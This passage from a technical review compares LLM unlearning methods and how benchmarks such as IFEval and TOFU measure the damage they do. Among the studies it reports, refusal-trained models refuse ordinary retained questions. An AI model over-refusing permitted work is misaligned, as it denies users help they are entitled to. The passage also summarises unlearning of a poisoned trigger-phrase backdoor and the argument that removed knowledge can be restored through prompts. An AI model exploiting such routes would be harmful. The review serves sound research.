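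Several experiments test the role of the weight by changing it. Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution to gradient ascent by p^α, so that a token counts for less as it becomes unlikely. With α = 5, the multiplier is only 0.03 when p is 0.5. They also tried a version of NPO that computes w for each token instead of the whole answer. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on 5% of TOFU, all with a KL retain term. High extraction strength suggests that the answers are still stored in the model, and utility is TOFU's combined score for retained abilities.

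| Method | Extraction strength, forget | Extraction strength, retain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.774 | 0.828 | 0.635 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.005 | 0.471 | 0.644 |
| NPO | 0.076 | 0.175 | 0.529 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.016 | 0.502 | 0.635 |

The difference between gradient ascent and its weighted version is good evidence that a push that does not fade causes most of the collapse. Wang and colleagues describe the weighting as a form of early stopping. The NPO comparison is less clear evidence because β also changed, from 0.5 to 4. Both comparisons measure retained facts more than the ability to follow instructions. In this setting, token-wise NPO also scored no better than the model before unlearning on TOFU's test of similarity to a retain-only model.

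Yuan and colleagues also tested the weight by making ten successive requests, each to forget 1% of TOFU. NPO's utility soon fell to about zero, although a single request for 10% had left it acceptable. For each new request, they used the previous unlearned model as p₀, which reset r and w to 1. When they kept the original model as p₀ throughout, utility stabilised. This is direct evidence that the shrinking weight protects the model. The remedy is awkward, though, because it requires keeping a copy of the original model, which still contains all the information to be forgotten.

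### Steering internal representations

RMU works on the activity inside the model instead of its output words. In their comparison of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues give the forget loss below. The retain loss beside it is the usual companion:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2\right], \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_0(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

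Here M_θ(x) is the activity in a chosen layer, M₀(x) is the original model's activity there, and the target c·u is a random vector u scaled by c.

This loss doesn't directly make any particular word less likely, so it doesn't directly suppress "She lives in" in answers about other people. The forget loss is also a squared distance, so it can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the activations near the target. Damage should therefore mostly affect inputs that resemble the forget set. On those inputs, the later layers receive a meaningless vector and may turn it into garbled text.

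The evidence for this account is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' test on 5% of TOFU, RMU left Llama-2-7B with a utility of 0.580, against 0.529 for NPO and zero for gradient ascent. On the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO did better, with 0.384 against RMU's 0.274. Their gradient analysis suggests that RMU, much like gradient ascent, harms retained data about as much as it affects the forget set, and that the result depends heavily on the layer and on c. RMU seems less damaging than gradient ascent, but none of these comparisons isolates the reason.

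Inputs that resemble the forget set can also be a broad category. The Qwen3-VL-8B model failed almost every picture question after RMU but did well on text alone. It may have learned to scramble its activations whenever a picture appeared.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to separate the two sets inside the model, so that a change to one disturbs the other less. For each forget-set example they make two slightly different versions, for instance by paraphrasing it, and compare their representations z_f and z_f⁺ with the representation z_r of a retained example:

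$$\ell_{\text{CL}} = -2\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{s(z_f, z_f^{+}) - s(z_f, z_r)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

The function s measures similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the two forget-set versions move closer together and away from the retained example. Researchers can add this loss to any other method.

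With Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, this term raised the utility of gradient difference from 0.539 to 0.674. Forget-set ROUGE-L also rose, from 0.283 to 0.400, so part of the gain probably came from weaker forgetting. With SimNPO, utility rose from 0.673 to 0.698 while forget-set ROUGE-L fell from 0.396 to 0.112. That fall isn't clearly an improvement, because Rezaei and colleagues' retain-only version of a similar model scored 0.39. Tang and Khanna also found that the term made output less coherent at its standard weight of 1, but not at 0.3.

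They then tested separation as a cause. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for five rounds with only the contrastive and retain losses, then ran ordinary unlearning for ten. Their overall score, which combines forgetting and utility, was 0.771 for SimNPO after this warm start and 0.734 for SimNPO alone, also trained for fifteen rounds. For NPO, the scores were 0.704 and 0.654. Separation does seem to help, but besides rearranging the model's representations, the warm start cut extraction strength from 0.890 to 0.434 and utility from 0.666 to 0.637 before unlearning began.

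The contrastive term may help more when requests keep coming. Over four successive requests to forget news articles, the model lost 37.1% of its retained knowledge with SimNPO alone and 3.0% with the contrastive term added. Forgetting also grew weaker from one request to the next.

Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, combine gradient ascent with a change to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier parts of the text or picture. Attention weights determine where the model looks, and attention values carry the content it takes from there. SIEVE pushes the values V towards zero on forget-set examples and keeps them near the original values V₀ on retained ones:

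$$\ell_f = \lambda_F\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log p_\theta\right] + \lambda_E\lVert V_\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_r = -\lambda_R\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log p_\theta\right] + \lambda_P\lVert V_\theta - V_0\rVert^2$$

The four λs set how much each term counts. The test is harder than the standard MLLMU-Bench one, because the model may have to forget someone's profession and still answer questions about the same person's hobby. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

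| Questions | Set | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Cloze before | Cloze after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a picture | Forget | 0.552 | 0.430 | 28.18% | 15.55% |
| With a picture | Retain | 0.394 | 0.391 | 29.59% | 27.95% |
| Text alone | Forget | 0.803 | 0.395 | 18.37% | 5.66% |
| Text alone | Retain | 0.625 | 0.418 | 18.00% | 17.84% |

With pictures, scores fell almost only on the material to be forgotten, in both generation and cloze tasks. With text alone, retain-set ROUGE-L dropped by a third, while cloze accuracy hardly changed and multiple-choice accuracy went from 49.03% to 48.53%. The model apparently kept the facts and could still fill in blanks, but the scores alone don't show what happened to its free-form answers.

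Comparisons with the other methods in the study are less safe, because several of their scores are identical for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. The experiments that remove one part of SIEVE at a time are more informative. Without the term that holds the attention values in place, ROUGE-L on retained picture questions fell to 0.213 and cloze accuracy to 8.27%. Without ordinary training on the retain set, they fell to 0.285 and 12.20%. SIEVE needs both parts, but holding the attention values in place made the larger difference.

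### Refusal training

$$\ell_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y'\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x)\right]$$

D_IDK is a list of refusals such as "I don't know". Yuan and colleagues used 100 of them. The model is trained on these refusals in the ordinary way. Because the loss cannot fall below zero and the target replies are fluent, this training is unlikely to make the model start producing gibberish.

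The weakness of refusal training is that its examples don't include the reason for refusing. If every forget-set question is about a person's life, "refuse questions about people's lives" fits the examples as well as "refuse questions about these 20 people". In an extreme case that Kim and colleagues found on TOFU, refusal training reduced ROUGE-L from 0.981 to 0.021 on retained authors and from 0.875 to 0.017 on general world facts, almost certainly because the model was refusing nearly everything.

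A standard retain term doesn't stop refusals from spreading to questions the model should still answer. Yuan and colleagues found that refusal training barely changed the probability of correct answers on the retain set, even though ROUGE-L there fell almost as much as on the forget set. Both can happen because each word's probability is measured with the correct preceding words supplied, while ROUGE-L scores the text the model generates. Suppose ten correct words each have a probability of 0.95, then the first drops to 0.40 while the "I" of "I don't know" rises to 0.50. The average probability of the correct words only falls to 0.895, but the model now opens with "I" and refuses. Because that average is still high, a retain term that rewards only the correct answer has little left to correct.

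Their remedy, the answer-preservation loss, compares the correct answer y with a refusal y′ for each retain-set question:

$$\ell_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\; y'\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{AP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[W\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log p_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\right], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+\left(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_\theta(y' \mid x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

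Training makes the refusal less likely and the correct answer more likely. The weight W strengthens this effect as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer. W is close to 0 when the answer is much more likely, equals one half when the two are equally likely, and approaches 1 as the refusal becomes much more likely.

In the experiment with 20 real people, refusal training with an ordinary retain term left utility on other people at zero. Replacing that term with the answer-preservation loss raised utility to 0.53, close to the original model's 0.61, and forgetting was just as strong. Both versions used the same forget loss, so the difference is good evidence that the missing penalty on refusals caused the over-refusal. TriviaQA accuracy recovered less, from 24.8% to 33.6%, against 51.1% for the original model. DPO also had zero utility, and its TriviaQA accuracy was lower than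 either version's, at 8.6%.

The new loss preserves performance only on the kinds of question in the retain set. When Yuan and colleagues made a model forget TOFU's fictional authors a tenth at a time, it kept answering questions about the remaining authors but began to fail on general knowledge as the retain set shrank. They prevented most of this decline by adding to the retain set examples from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of instructions and replies. An evaluator whose model refuses too much could try the same simple fix.

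Refusal training can also leave the fact in the model. Wang and colleagues tested a closely related method that trains the model to give new answers to forget-set questions. On Llama-2-7B with 5% of TOFU, extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.774 to 0.844, so the original answers became slightly easier to extract.

### Training on replacement answers

ReLearn also uses ordinary training, but its replacement answers respond to the question. For a question about how to reach an invented woman named Isabella Marquez, the new answer is that people can contact her through "conventional electronic communication channels". A language model writes these vague answers and checks them for private details. It also rewrites each question in four ways, using different phrasing, added context, noise, and altered logic, such as asking about the parts of an email address instead of the address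 itself.

Xu and colleagues turn some answers into sentences for the model to complete, so that it doesn't learn the new reply only in question-and-answer form. They then mix in an equal amount of general question-and-answer and chat data. With D̃_f as the replacement data and D_g as the general data, the loss is

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_f\cup D_g}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \ell_{\text{GD}} + \ell_{\text{KL}}$$

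ReLearn's training loss has no term that lowers the probability of any answer. ReLearn kept a retain-set ROUGE-L of 0.69 on KnowUnDo and 0.98 on TOFU, while the best versions of NPO kept 0.49 and 0.54. GPT-4o rated the fluency of ReLearn's answers to retained questions 4.99 out of 5 on both datasets. Preparing the data and training took about four hours for KnowUnDo.

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor fluency of gradient ascent and NPO to a "probability seesaw". Probabilities over the vocabulary must sum to one, so when training suppresses a word, others must rise, but the loss doesn't determine which. Judging by the gradient, the next most likely word gains most at first, because pushing one word down raises every other word's score in proportion to its current probability. That word may be another private detail. Once it leads to something the training also suppresses, the probability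 shifts again and can end up on words that make no sense.

The evidence for this account is observational. Xu and colleagues looked at the five most likely next words in each model and saw the pattern they describe. They also traced how a reply about an address formed from layer to layer. The NPO model still activated the idea of an address in its early layers, but from about the 20th layer on it produced only "at". ReLearn's better results don't show whether the account is right, because ReLearn also had general chat data that the other methods lacked. Weighted gradient ascent is some evidence against the stronger claim that suppression itself causes the damage, since it suppresses words and the model still kept its utility. However, Wang and colleagues didn't measure fluency.

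General tests can miss the damage entirely. Human volunteers found the gradient-ascent model's replies almost unreadable, yet it scored 44.2% on MMLU and 18.6% on GSM8K, close to the original model's 45.2% and 19.0%. Some facts missing from the broken replies were also still in the models. When Xu and colleagues stored the parameters in a less precise number format, the forgetting rate fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and by 18.2% for NPO, while ReLearn's rose by 1.4%.

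### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

Kim and colleagues base their warning against asking a model to forget things it never learned on an experiment from September 2026. They chose 20 TOFU authors and took 15 questions about each. The model had learned the answers to ten of these questions and had never seen the facts covered by the other five. A removal request named five of the ten learned facts. The researchers ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on the five requested facts per author, then repeated the run with the five unseen facts added.

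| Forget set | Known, requested facts: probability | ROUGE-L | Retained authors: probability | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.424 | 0.658 | 0.640 |
| Known and unknown facts | 0.292 | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.609 |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved forgetting, but it cut the probability of correct answers about retained authors from 0.658 to 0.412. ROUGE-L fell by only 0.031, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed most of the extra damage.

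The 1 − p formula helps explain why. A memorised token with a probability of 0.995 starts with a push of only 0.005, while a token the model doesn't expect gets almost the full push from the first step. Unknown facts therefore dominate early training, and because the model has no such facts to lose, the updates change how it answers in general. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient from the unknown facts overlapped far more with the gradient for retained authors than the gradient from the known facts did. The evidence is fairly strong because their experiment changed the forget set directly. However, the second forget set was also twice as large, and a run with an equal number of extra *known* facts would have strengthened the evidence by controlling for size.

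One remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a person, splits the replies into single facts and prompts for further details. It then asks about each fact several times and drops those that get contradictory answers. On TOFU, 54% of the resulting items were facts the model had never been taught, compared with 91% when a model listed question-and-answer pairs about the person. After gradient ascent on the CONFS items, ROUGE-L was 0.374 on the forget set and 0.847 on the retain set, compared with 0.837 and 0.784 after gradient ascent on the listed pairs.

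But mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark's real forget set contains only facts the model had learned, yet gradient ascent on it gave a ROUGE-L of 0.542 on the forget set and 0.566 on the retain set, worse than CONFS on both. The wording and number of the questions, or the training settings, must also matter.

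## Testing instruction-following directly

Generation and cloze scores are only indirect evidence of instruction-following, because lost facts, refusals and changes of wording also lower them. To test instruction-following directly, evaluators can give the model instructions that require no particular fact, such as writing a product description without commas, and check whether it follows them.

### How IFEval works

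*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the usual direct test of instruction-following. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include setting a number of words or paragraphs, requiring or forbidding certain words, and asking for capital letters, a particular closing phrase or a reply in JSON, a standard data format. The test leaves out instructions such as "Write with a funny tone" because two readers could disagree about whether the model had followed them.

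The researchers wrote the prompts by adding up to three randomly chosen instructions to each request. They used a language model to find contradictory combinations and reword the rest, then edited the results by hand.

IFEval's four scores measure accuracy at either the prompt level or the instruction level. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model follows every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that it follows. A model that follows two of the three instructions in a prompt gets no prompt-level credit. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts.

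Each of these accuracies comes in a strict and a loose version. Strict matching checks the reply as the model wrote it. Loose matching also checks it with the first line, the last line and the asterisks that mark bold text removed, in every combination, which makes eight versions including the original. It counts the instruction as followed if any version passes, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't by itself make the reply fail. But a reply over the word limit can pass after losing a line, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement. If only the strict score fell after unlearning, that would suggest that the model had picked up a habit such as adding an opening line but could otherwise still do what the prompt asks.

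IFEval checks only the form of a reply. For example, one prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with a limit of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so "I don't know" would pass. A collapsed model's output of "at at at at" also satisfies any instruction to write in lowercase, avoid commas or leave out certain other words. A broken model can therefore score above zero, and an evaluator can measure this floor by submitting the same nonsense reply to all 541 prompts.

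IFEval's prompts also contain no pictures, so it could easily have missed the damage to the Qwen3-VL-8B model that wrote gibberish only when a question came with a picture.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses two newer tests alongside IFEval. IFBench is harder and has 58 types of checkable instruction. FollowBench adds instructions about style and situation and makes them stricter step by step, but it needs a language model as judge, so its scores depend on whether the judge is right.

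### The smallest difference one run can show

With only 541 prompts, chance alone moves the score by a few points. If a model passes a share p of the prompts, the standard error of its prompt-level accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{541}}$$

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.0215. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or 0.030, and a difference has to exceed about twice that, 0.06, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For models that pass 80% of the prompts, the threshold is about 0.05. At p = 0.5, the test would still miss a true loss of 0.06 about half the time, and the loss would have to be about 0.085 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

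Comparing the two models prompt by prompt gives a sharper test, because most prompts are easy or hard for both. Let b be the number of prompts that only the original model passes and c the number that only the unlearned model passes. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/541, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{541}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{541}\,}$$

Suppose b is 50 and c is 30. The unlearned model's score has then fallen by 0.037, which is only 1.2 standard errors by the first method but 2.2 by the second. The second method needs the result for every prompt, so an evaluator should keep those results as well as the totals.

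Neither formula covers the variation between unlearning runs. Measuring it requires repeating the training with the same method and different random seeds.

### Twelve methods on hazardous knowledge

Fan and colleagues used IFEval in their comparison of twelve methods. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology learned in pretraining. The forget set was plain text about biosecurity, and each method ran for 125 steps. The test questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and they scored both the option the model chose and the answer it wrote.

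For the written answers they used entailment, with a separate model judging whether each answer implied the correct one. Two sample answers came before each question, to stop the model from losing marks over format alone. These are the shares of answers that implied the correct one:

| Group | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent and its variants | Gradient difference 0.03, NPO 0.02, SimNPO 0.00, two versions of NPO hardened against attack 0.00 |
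| Changes to internal representations | RMU 0.16, RR 0.18, RMU+LAT 0.21, TAR 0.00 |
| Refusal methods | ELM 0.38, DPO 0.24, refusal training with answer preservation 0.07 |

A larger entailment model and GPT-4o-mini gave much the same ranking. But the near-zero scores are ambiguous in the same way as a low ROUGE-L score, since gibberish doesn't imply the correct answer either. For example, NPO's printed answer, the repeated string "@nate", would count as forgetting.

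The study's analysis of logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, shows how a model in that state can still seem to answer a multiple-choice question. After NPO, all four option letters had similarly low logits, while tokens of malformed text had much higher ones. Multiple-choice scoring compares only the four letters, so the NPO model's wrong choice is weak evidence that it had lost that fact specifically. RMU left the logits closer to the original model's and changed how the four letters ranked. That looks more like a targeted change, but RMU's written answer to the same example question was also malformed.

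Fan and colleagues tested what the models could still do outside the material they were meant to forget. They used three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA for maths, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions) and two tests that require written answers (IFEval and the maths problems of GSM8K). They found that models unlearned with NPO and similar methods lost far more on the written tests than on multiple choice, while models unlearned with RMU kept more of their ability to write.

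They plotted the Llama scores in a chart and listed figures for a second model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Test | Form | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (lower is better) | Multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, entailment (lower is better) | Written | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Written | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | Written | 0.14 | 0.45 |

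The IFEval gap of 0.31 is at least five times what chance could plausibly produce. On the multiple-choice rows alone, the two models look about equally good. The table has no row for Qwen2.5-14B before unlearning, so it doesn't show whether RMU's 0.45 is itself a drop from the original model's score.

The IFEval score also doesn't show that NPO damaged instruction-following in particular. The NPO model solved none of the GSM8K maths problems, so it had probably lost the ability to write a usable solution, and a model in that state will fail most of IFEval whether or not it understands the instructions. Its output wasn't all gibberish, because 28% of its answers about hazardous biology still implied the correct one. It may have been able to write a short reply after two sample answers but not the longer replies that GSM8K and IFEval need. Reading the failed IFEval replies would help settle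 this, since a fluent essay that breaks a no-commas instruction shows a different fault from a page of repeated tokens.

The claim that multiple choice conceals the damage is weaker for Llama. In a separate test of compression, Fan and colleagues report MMLU scores of 46% after NPO and 60% after RMU, before any compression. Yuan and colleagues measured 63.8% for the same Llama model before unlearning. Guessing gives 25%, so the NPO model had lost almost half of its accuracy above chance, and MMLU alone would have been enough to detect the damage.

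Among the refusal methods, DPO kept IFEval and GSM8K scores comparable to the original model's. Refusal training with answer preservation did much worse, although a few rounds of DPO beforehand made the drop smaller. Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite ranking when models had to forget 20 real people. In their test, DPO scored zero on utility and answer preservation scored 0.53. They measured utility with factual questions about other people, which a model fails if it refuses too readily. IFEval consists mostly of writing tasks, which are less likely to trigger a refusal.

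Results from Ye and colleagues fit this explanation. Refusal training and DPO hardly changed their models' scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, which requires written answers. A good IFEval score therefore doesn't rule out over-refusal, so evaluators of refusal-trained models should also count refusals on neutral factual questions.

The families also trained on different data, which weakens the comparison between them. NPO and RMU used plain biosecurity text, while the refusal methods used question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o generated from it. Training on questions and answers may have helped DPO keep its IFEval score, independently of its loss function. Running NPO on the same pairs would separate the two effects.

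### When fine-tuning lowers the score first

Fan and colleagues chose WMDP partly because many other benchmarks damage the model before unlearning begins. TOFU and MUSE (a benchmark of news articles and books) both start by fine-tuning a model on the benchmark's own material. When Fan and colleagues followed both procedures, IFEval scores dropped substantially after this fine-tuning.

There are thus three models to compare: the one the developer released, the original model that results from fine-tuning, and the unlearned model. With S for the IFEval score,

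$$S_{\text{released}} - S_{\text{unlearned}} = (S_{\text{released}} - S_{\text{original}}) + (S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{unlearned}})$$

Only the last bracket measures the effect of unlearning. If the scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.47, the unlearned model scores 0.23 lower than the released one, but unlearning caused only 0.03 of that loss.

Using the original model as the baseline corrects the arithmetic, but an unlearning method can still look harmless if fine-tuning had already destroyed the skills that unlearning would have damaged first. A deployed chat model still has those skills, so the small loss in the example may not carry over to it. A retain-only model is a useful comparison because it has gone through the same kind of fine-tuning without the forget set. If it also scores 0.47, the unlearned model follows instructions as well as would be expected after successful forgetting.

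In their MLLMU-Bench study, Liu and colleagues also took their "before" scores from models that had already been fine-tuned, in this case on 500 invented profiles. The drops they report therefore measure unlearning, but the models may already have been worse at following instructions than the released versions.

### Two studies with smaller differences

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) tried to remove a bad habit instead of a set of facts. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with some poisoned ones, in which a trigger phrase such as "aloha" led to irrelevant science fiction. They then tried to unlearn the habit using about 40 of the poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones. Training used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters.

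All three methods in the table combine gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with ordinary training on the clean ones. LoReUn weights the poisoned examples according to the model's loss on them. RapidUn sets the weights by estimating how much each example influences the others.

| Model | Replies still contaminated | Prompts, strict | Instructions, strict | Prompts, loose | Instructions, loose |
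|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 84% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Equal weights | 25% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| LoReUn | 21% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| RapidUn | 15% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Strict prompt-level accuracy fell by 0.05 or 0.06 under all three methods. Each fall is about two standard errors, so any one of them could be chance, but all are in the same direction. The differences between methods on this measure are far too small to matter.

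Instruction-level accuracy separates the methods better. It fell by 0.09 with equal weights, which is more than three standard errors even if each prompt counts as a single observation. It fell by only 0.03 with RapidUn, which also removed more of the habit. Both models failed 38% of prompts, but the equal-weights model broke 30% of the instructions and RapidUn's broke 24%. The equal-weights model therefore tended to miss more instructions in each prompt it failed.

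Zhao and colleagues trained a control on the clean examples alone, without unlearning, but report no IFEval score for it. If that control had also lost 0.05, the shared loss would come from the extra training, not gradient ascent. Their baseline is itself a poisoned, fine-tuned model, so the table doesn't show how far 0.68 is below the released Llama's score.

Tang and Khanna report even smaller differences. They took a public three-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on TOFU and unlearned some of its authors using SimNPO, with and without their contrastive term. Strict prompt-level accuracy was 0.4824 without the term and 0.4861 with it, a difference of two prompts out of 541. The other three IFEval scores fell slightly with the term. The largest drop was in loose prompt-level accuracy, from 0.5749 to 0.5545, which is 11 prompts or 0.67 standard errors. Across 13 general scores,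 including these four, Tang and Khanna found no difference larger than 1.2 standard errors where they could calculate a standard error, and they sensibly describe the model's abilities as preserved rather than improved.

Adding the contrastive term to SimNPO does not measurably lower the IFEval score. This comparison can't show how much SimNPO itself lowers it, because both models have gone through unlearning and the table includes neither the fine-tuned model nor the released one. A score of 0.48 is consistent with either no loss from unlearning or a large one. The GSM8K score of 0.64 does rule out the kind of collapse that left Qwen2.5-14B unable to solve any maths problems after NPO.

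### Why the results differ

The studies don't contradict one another, because each makes a different comparison.

| Study | What the model had to lose | Comparison | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Hazardous knowledge from pretraining | NPO and RMU | 0.14 and 0.45 |
| Zhao and colleagues | A habit from recent fine-tuning | Before unlearning and after RapidUn | 0.68 and 0.62 |
| Tang and Khanna | Invented authors from recent fine-tuning | SimNPO without and with the contrastive term | 0.4824 and 0.4861 |

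The tasks probably differ in difficulty. Biology knowledge from pretraining draws on many texts and overlaps with much that the model should keep, whereas a habit learned from 799 poisoned examples may be easier to isolate. Fan and colleagues' settings also apply more forgetting pressure, using about 500 passages of forget-set text over 125 steps. RapidUn's two passes over the data used poisoned examples only about 80 times and changed only the added parameters. RapidUn also left 15% of triggered replies contaminated, compared with 5% for a model retrained on clean data.

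The effect of a single unlearning method can vary widely. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, NPO left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 69.3% on GSM8K, while in Fan and colleagues' test it left Qwen2.5-14B with a score of zero. Neither study supports the general conclusion that NPO damages instruction-following.

A small drop in instruction-following can mean that an unlearning method did very little. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared twelve methods by how much they change the model's sensitivity to its parameters, which is how strongly the loss on a text responds to a change in each parameter. They measured this on text to forget, related text to keep and general text, and call a method a "no-op" if the change stays below 1.5% on all three kinds of text. With Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, three methods changed sensitivity on the text to forget by less than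 0.1%. An excellent IFEval score after one of these would not be a reason to choose it. A no-op can also still damage the model. Obliviate, one of the three, raised perplexity on general text by 70%.

A drop in IFEval score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the model forgot. It would be fairer to tune each method until it reaches the same forget-set score and then compare IFEval scores. A model that produces gibberish could also reach that forget-set score, so the evaluator would have to check that the forget-set answers are readable.

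### Judged answers

IFEval does not measure answer quality, so some studies ask a judge whether the unlearned model's answers have become worse. For models unlearned on TOFU, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports win rates against the original model, where 50% means no difference.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a win rate of 45.0% after DPO, 53.5% after NPO and 60.5% after ATWU, a method that weights tokens by their importance. All three models scored within 0.3 points of the original on MMLU. The win rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 comparisons and a standard error of about 3.5 points. If so, the differences from 50% could be chance for DPO and NPO, but probably not for ATWU.

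The fine-tuning confound may explain why unlearning would improve a model's answers, which otherwise seems odd. The original model here had already been trained on TOFU's biographies. If that training made its answers worse, an unlearning method with a strong retain term, or one that weakens the TOFU style, could undo some of the harm. Comparing the original and unlearned models with the released Llama would test this.

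JensUn seriously damaged a stronger model while making it forget very little. Extraction strength on the forget set fell only from 0.977 to 0.887, so most of the answers remained easy to extract. MMLU went from 66.6% to 66.5%, but the win rate was only 19.5%, and the measure of repetition changed far more than it did for the other methods. Someone who saw only the forget-set score and MMLU would have concluded that the method did almost nothing.

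A paper that reports AlpacaEval results may not have run a judged comparison. The name usually means that a language model compares two answers to the same request, but Ye and colleagues use it for the average entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, which measures how varied the text is. That score would be low for "at at at at" but very high for random words, and it might also be high for a varied set of fluent refusals.

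### Damage that general prompts miss

General tests can also miss damage close to the forget set. Tang and Khanna's two models had nearly identical IFEval scores but answered the 400 forget-set questions very differently. A gibberish classifier gave the answers an average clean-text probability of 0.868 without the contrastive term and 0.585 with it at its standard weight. The most frequent four-token sequence made up 5.6% of the four-token sequences in the answers without the term and 47.4% with it. Neither model refused any questions, so the model with the term often repeated itself where a user would expect an answer or a polite refusal. Tang and Khanna point out that this repetition improves their forgetting score because it doesn't reproduce the forgotten answer.

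The damage can extend to related material that the model should keep. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test, RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on the text to forget and about 100-fold on other text from the same fields. Perplexity on general text didn't change. IFEval's requests for essays and funny names have little to do with biosecurity, so a model with this damage could pass IFEval and still be useless to a biology student.

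An evaluator can test whether unlearning has damaged instruction-following only on certain topics by attaching IFEval's instructions to questions about different subjects. One prompt could be "In one sentence, without commas, say where Lena Forsberg lives", where Forsberg is a person to be forgotten. The same instruction would be attached to questions about a similar person in the retain set and about a well-known city. The program would check only the form, so "She lives in Bergen" would pass even if the fact is wrong. If the pass rate fell only for the people to be forgotten, the damage would be local. If it also fell for the retained people but not for the city, the model would have trouble following instructions in questions about this kind of person generally, which a standard IFEval run would probably not reveal.

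## Testing whether the model still uses context and answers as users expect

IFEval's prompts give the model no document to read, but many real requests do. Suppose someone pastes Lena Forsberg's CV into a model that has unlearned her, then asks where she lives. The model should no longer remember the answer, but it should still be able to find it in the CV. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) call this ability contextual utility in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, and found that several common unlearning methods destroy it.

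### Should the model answer from a supplied document?

When a developer deletes data to protect privacy or copyright, there are good reasons to let the model answer. The person pasting the CV may be Forsberg herself, and someone who owns a book may want a summary of a chapter the developer removed from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing content in a model's outputs. It points out that a deletion request under European law may have nothing to do with suppressing outputs, although lawyers still dispute how that law applies to trained models.

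A retain-only model would also be able to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. A successfully unlearned model should be able to do the same. If a model breaks down whenever a page mentions Lena Forsberg, people can also infer that she was probably in the forget set.

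The argument against answering from context applies to dangerous knowledge. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that removing such knowledge doesn't prevent its use if a user can put it back through the prompt. In their example, a model has forgotten what a tiger is but still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define "tiger" in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing its knowledge of stripes as well would damage what it knows about zebras. Even a model trained only on the retained data has this weakness, so they conclude that developers also need to filter content. They explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy from their argument.

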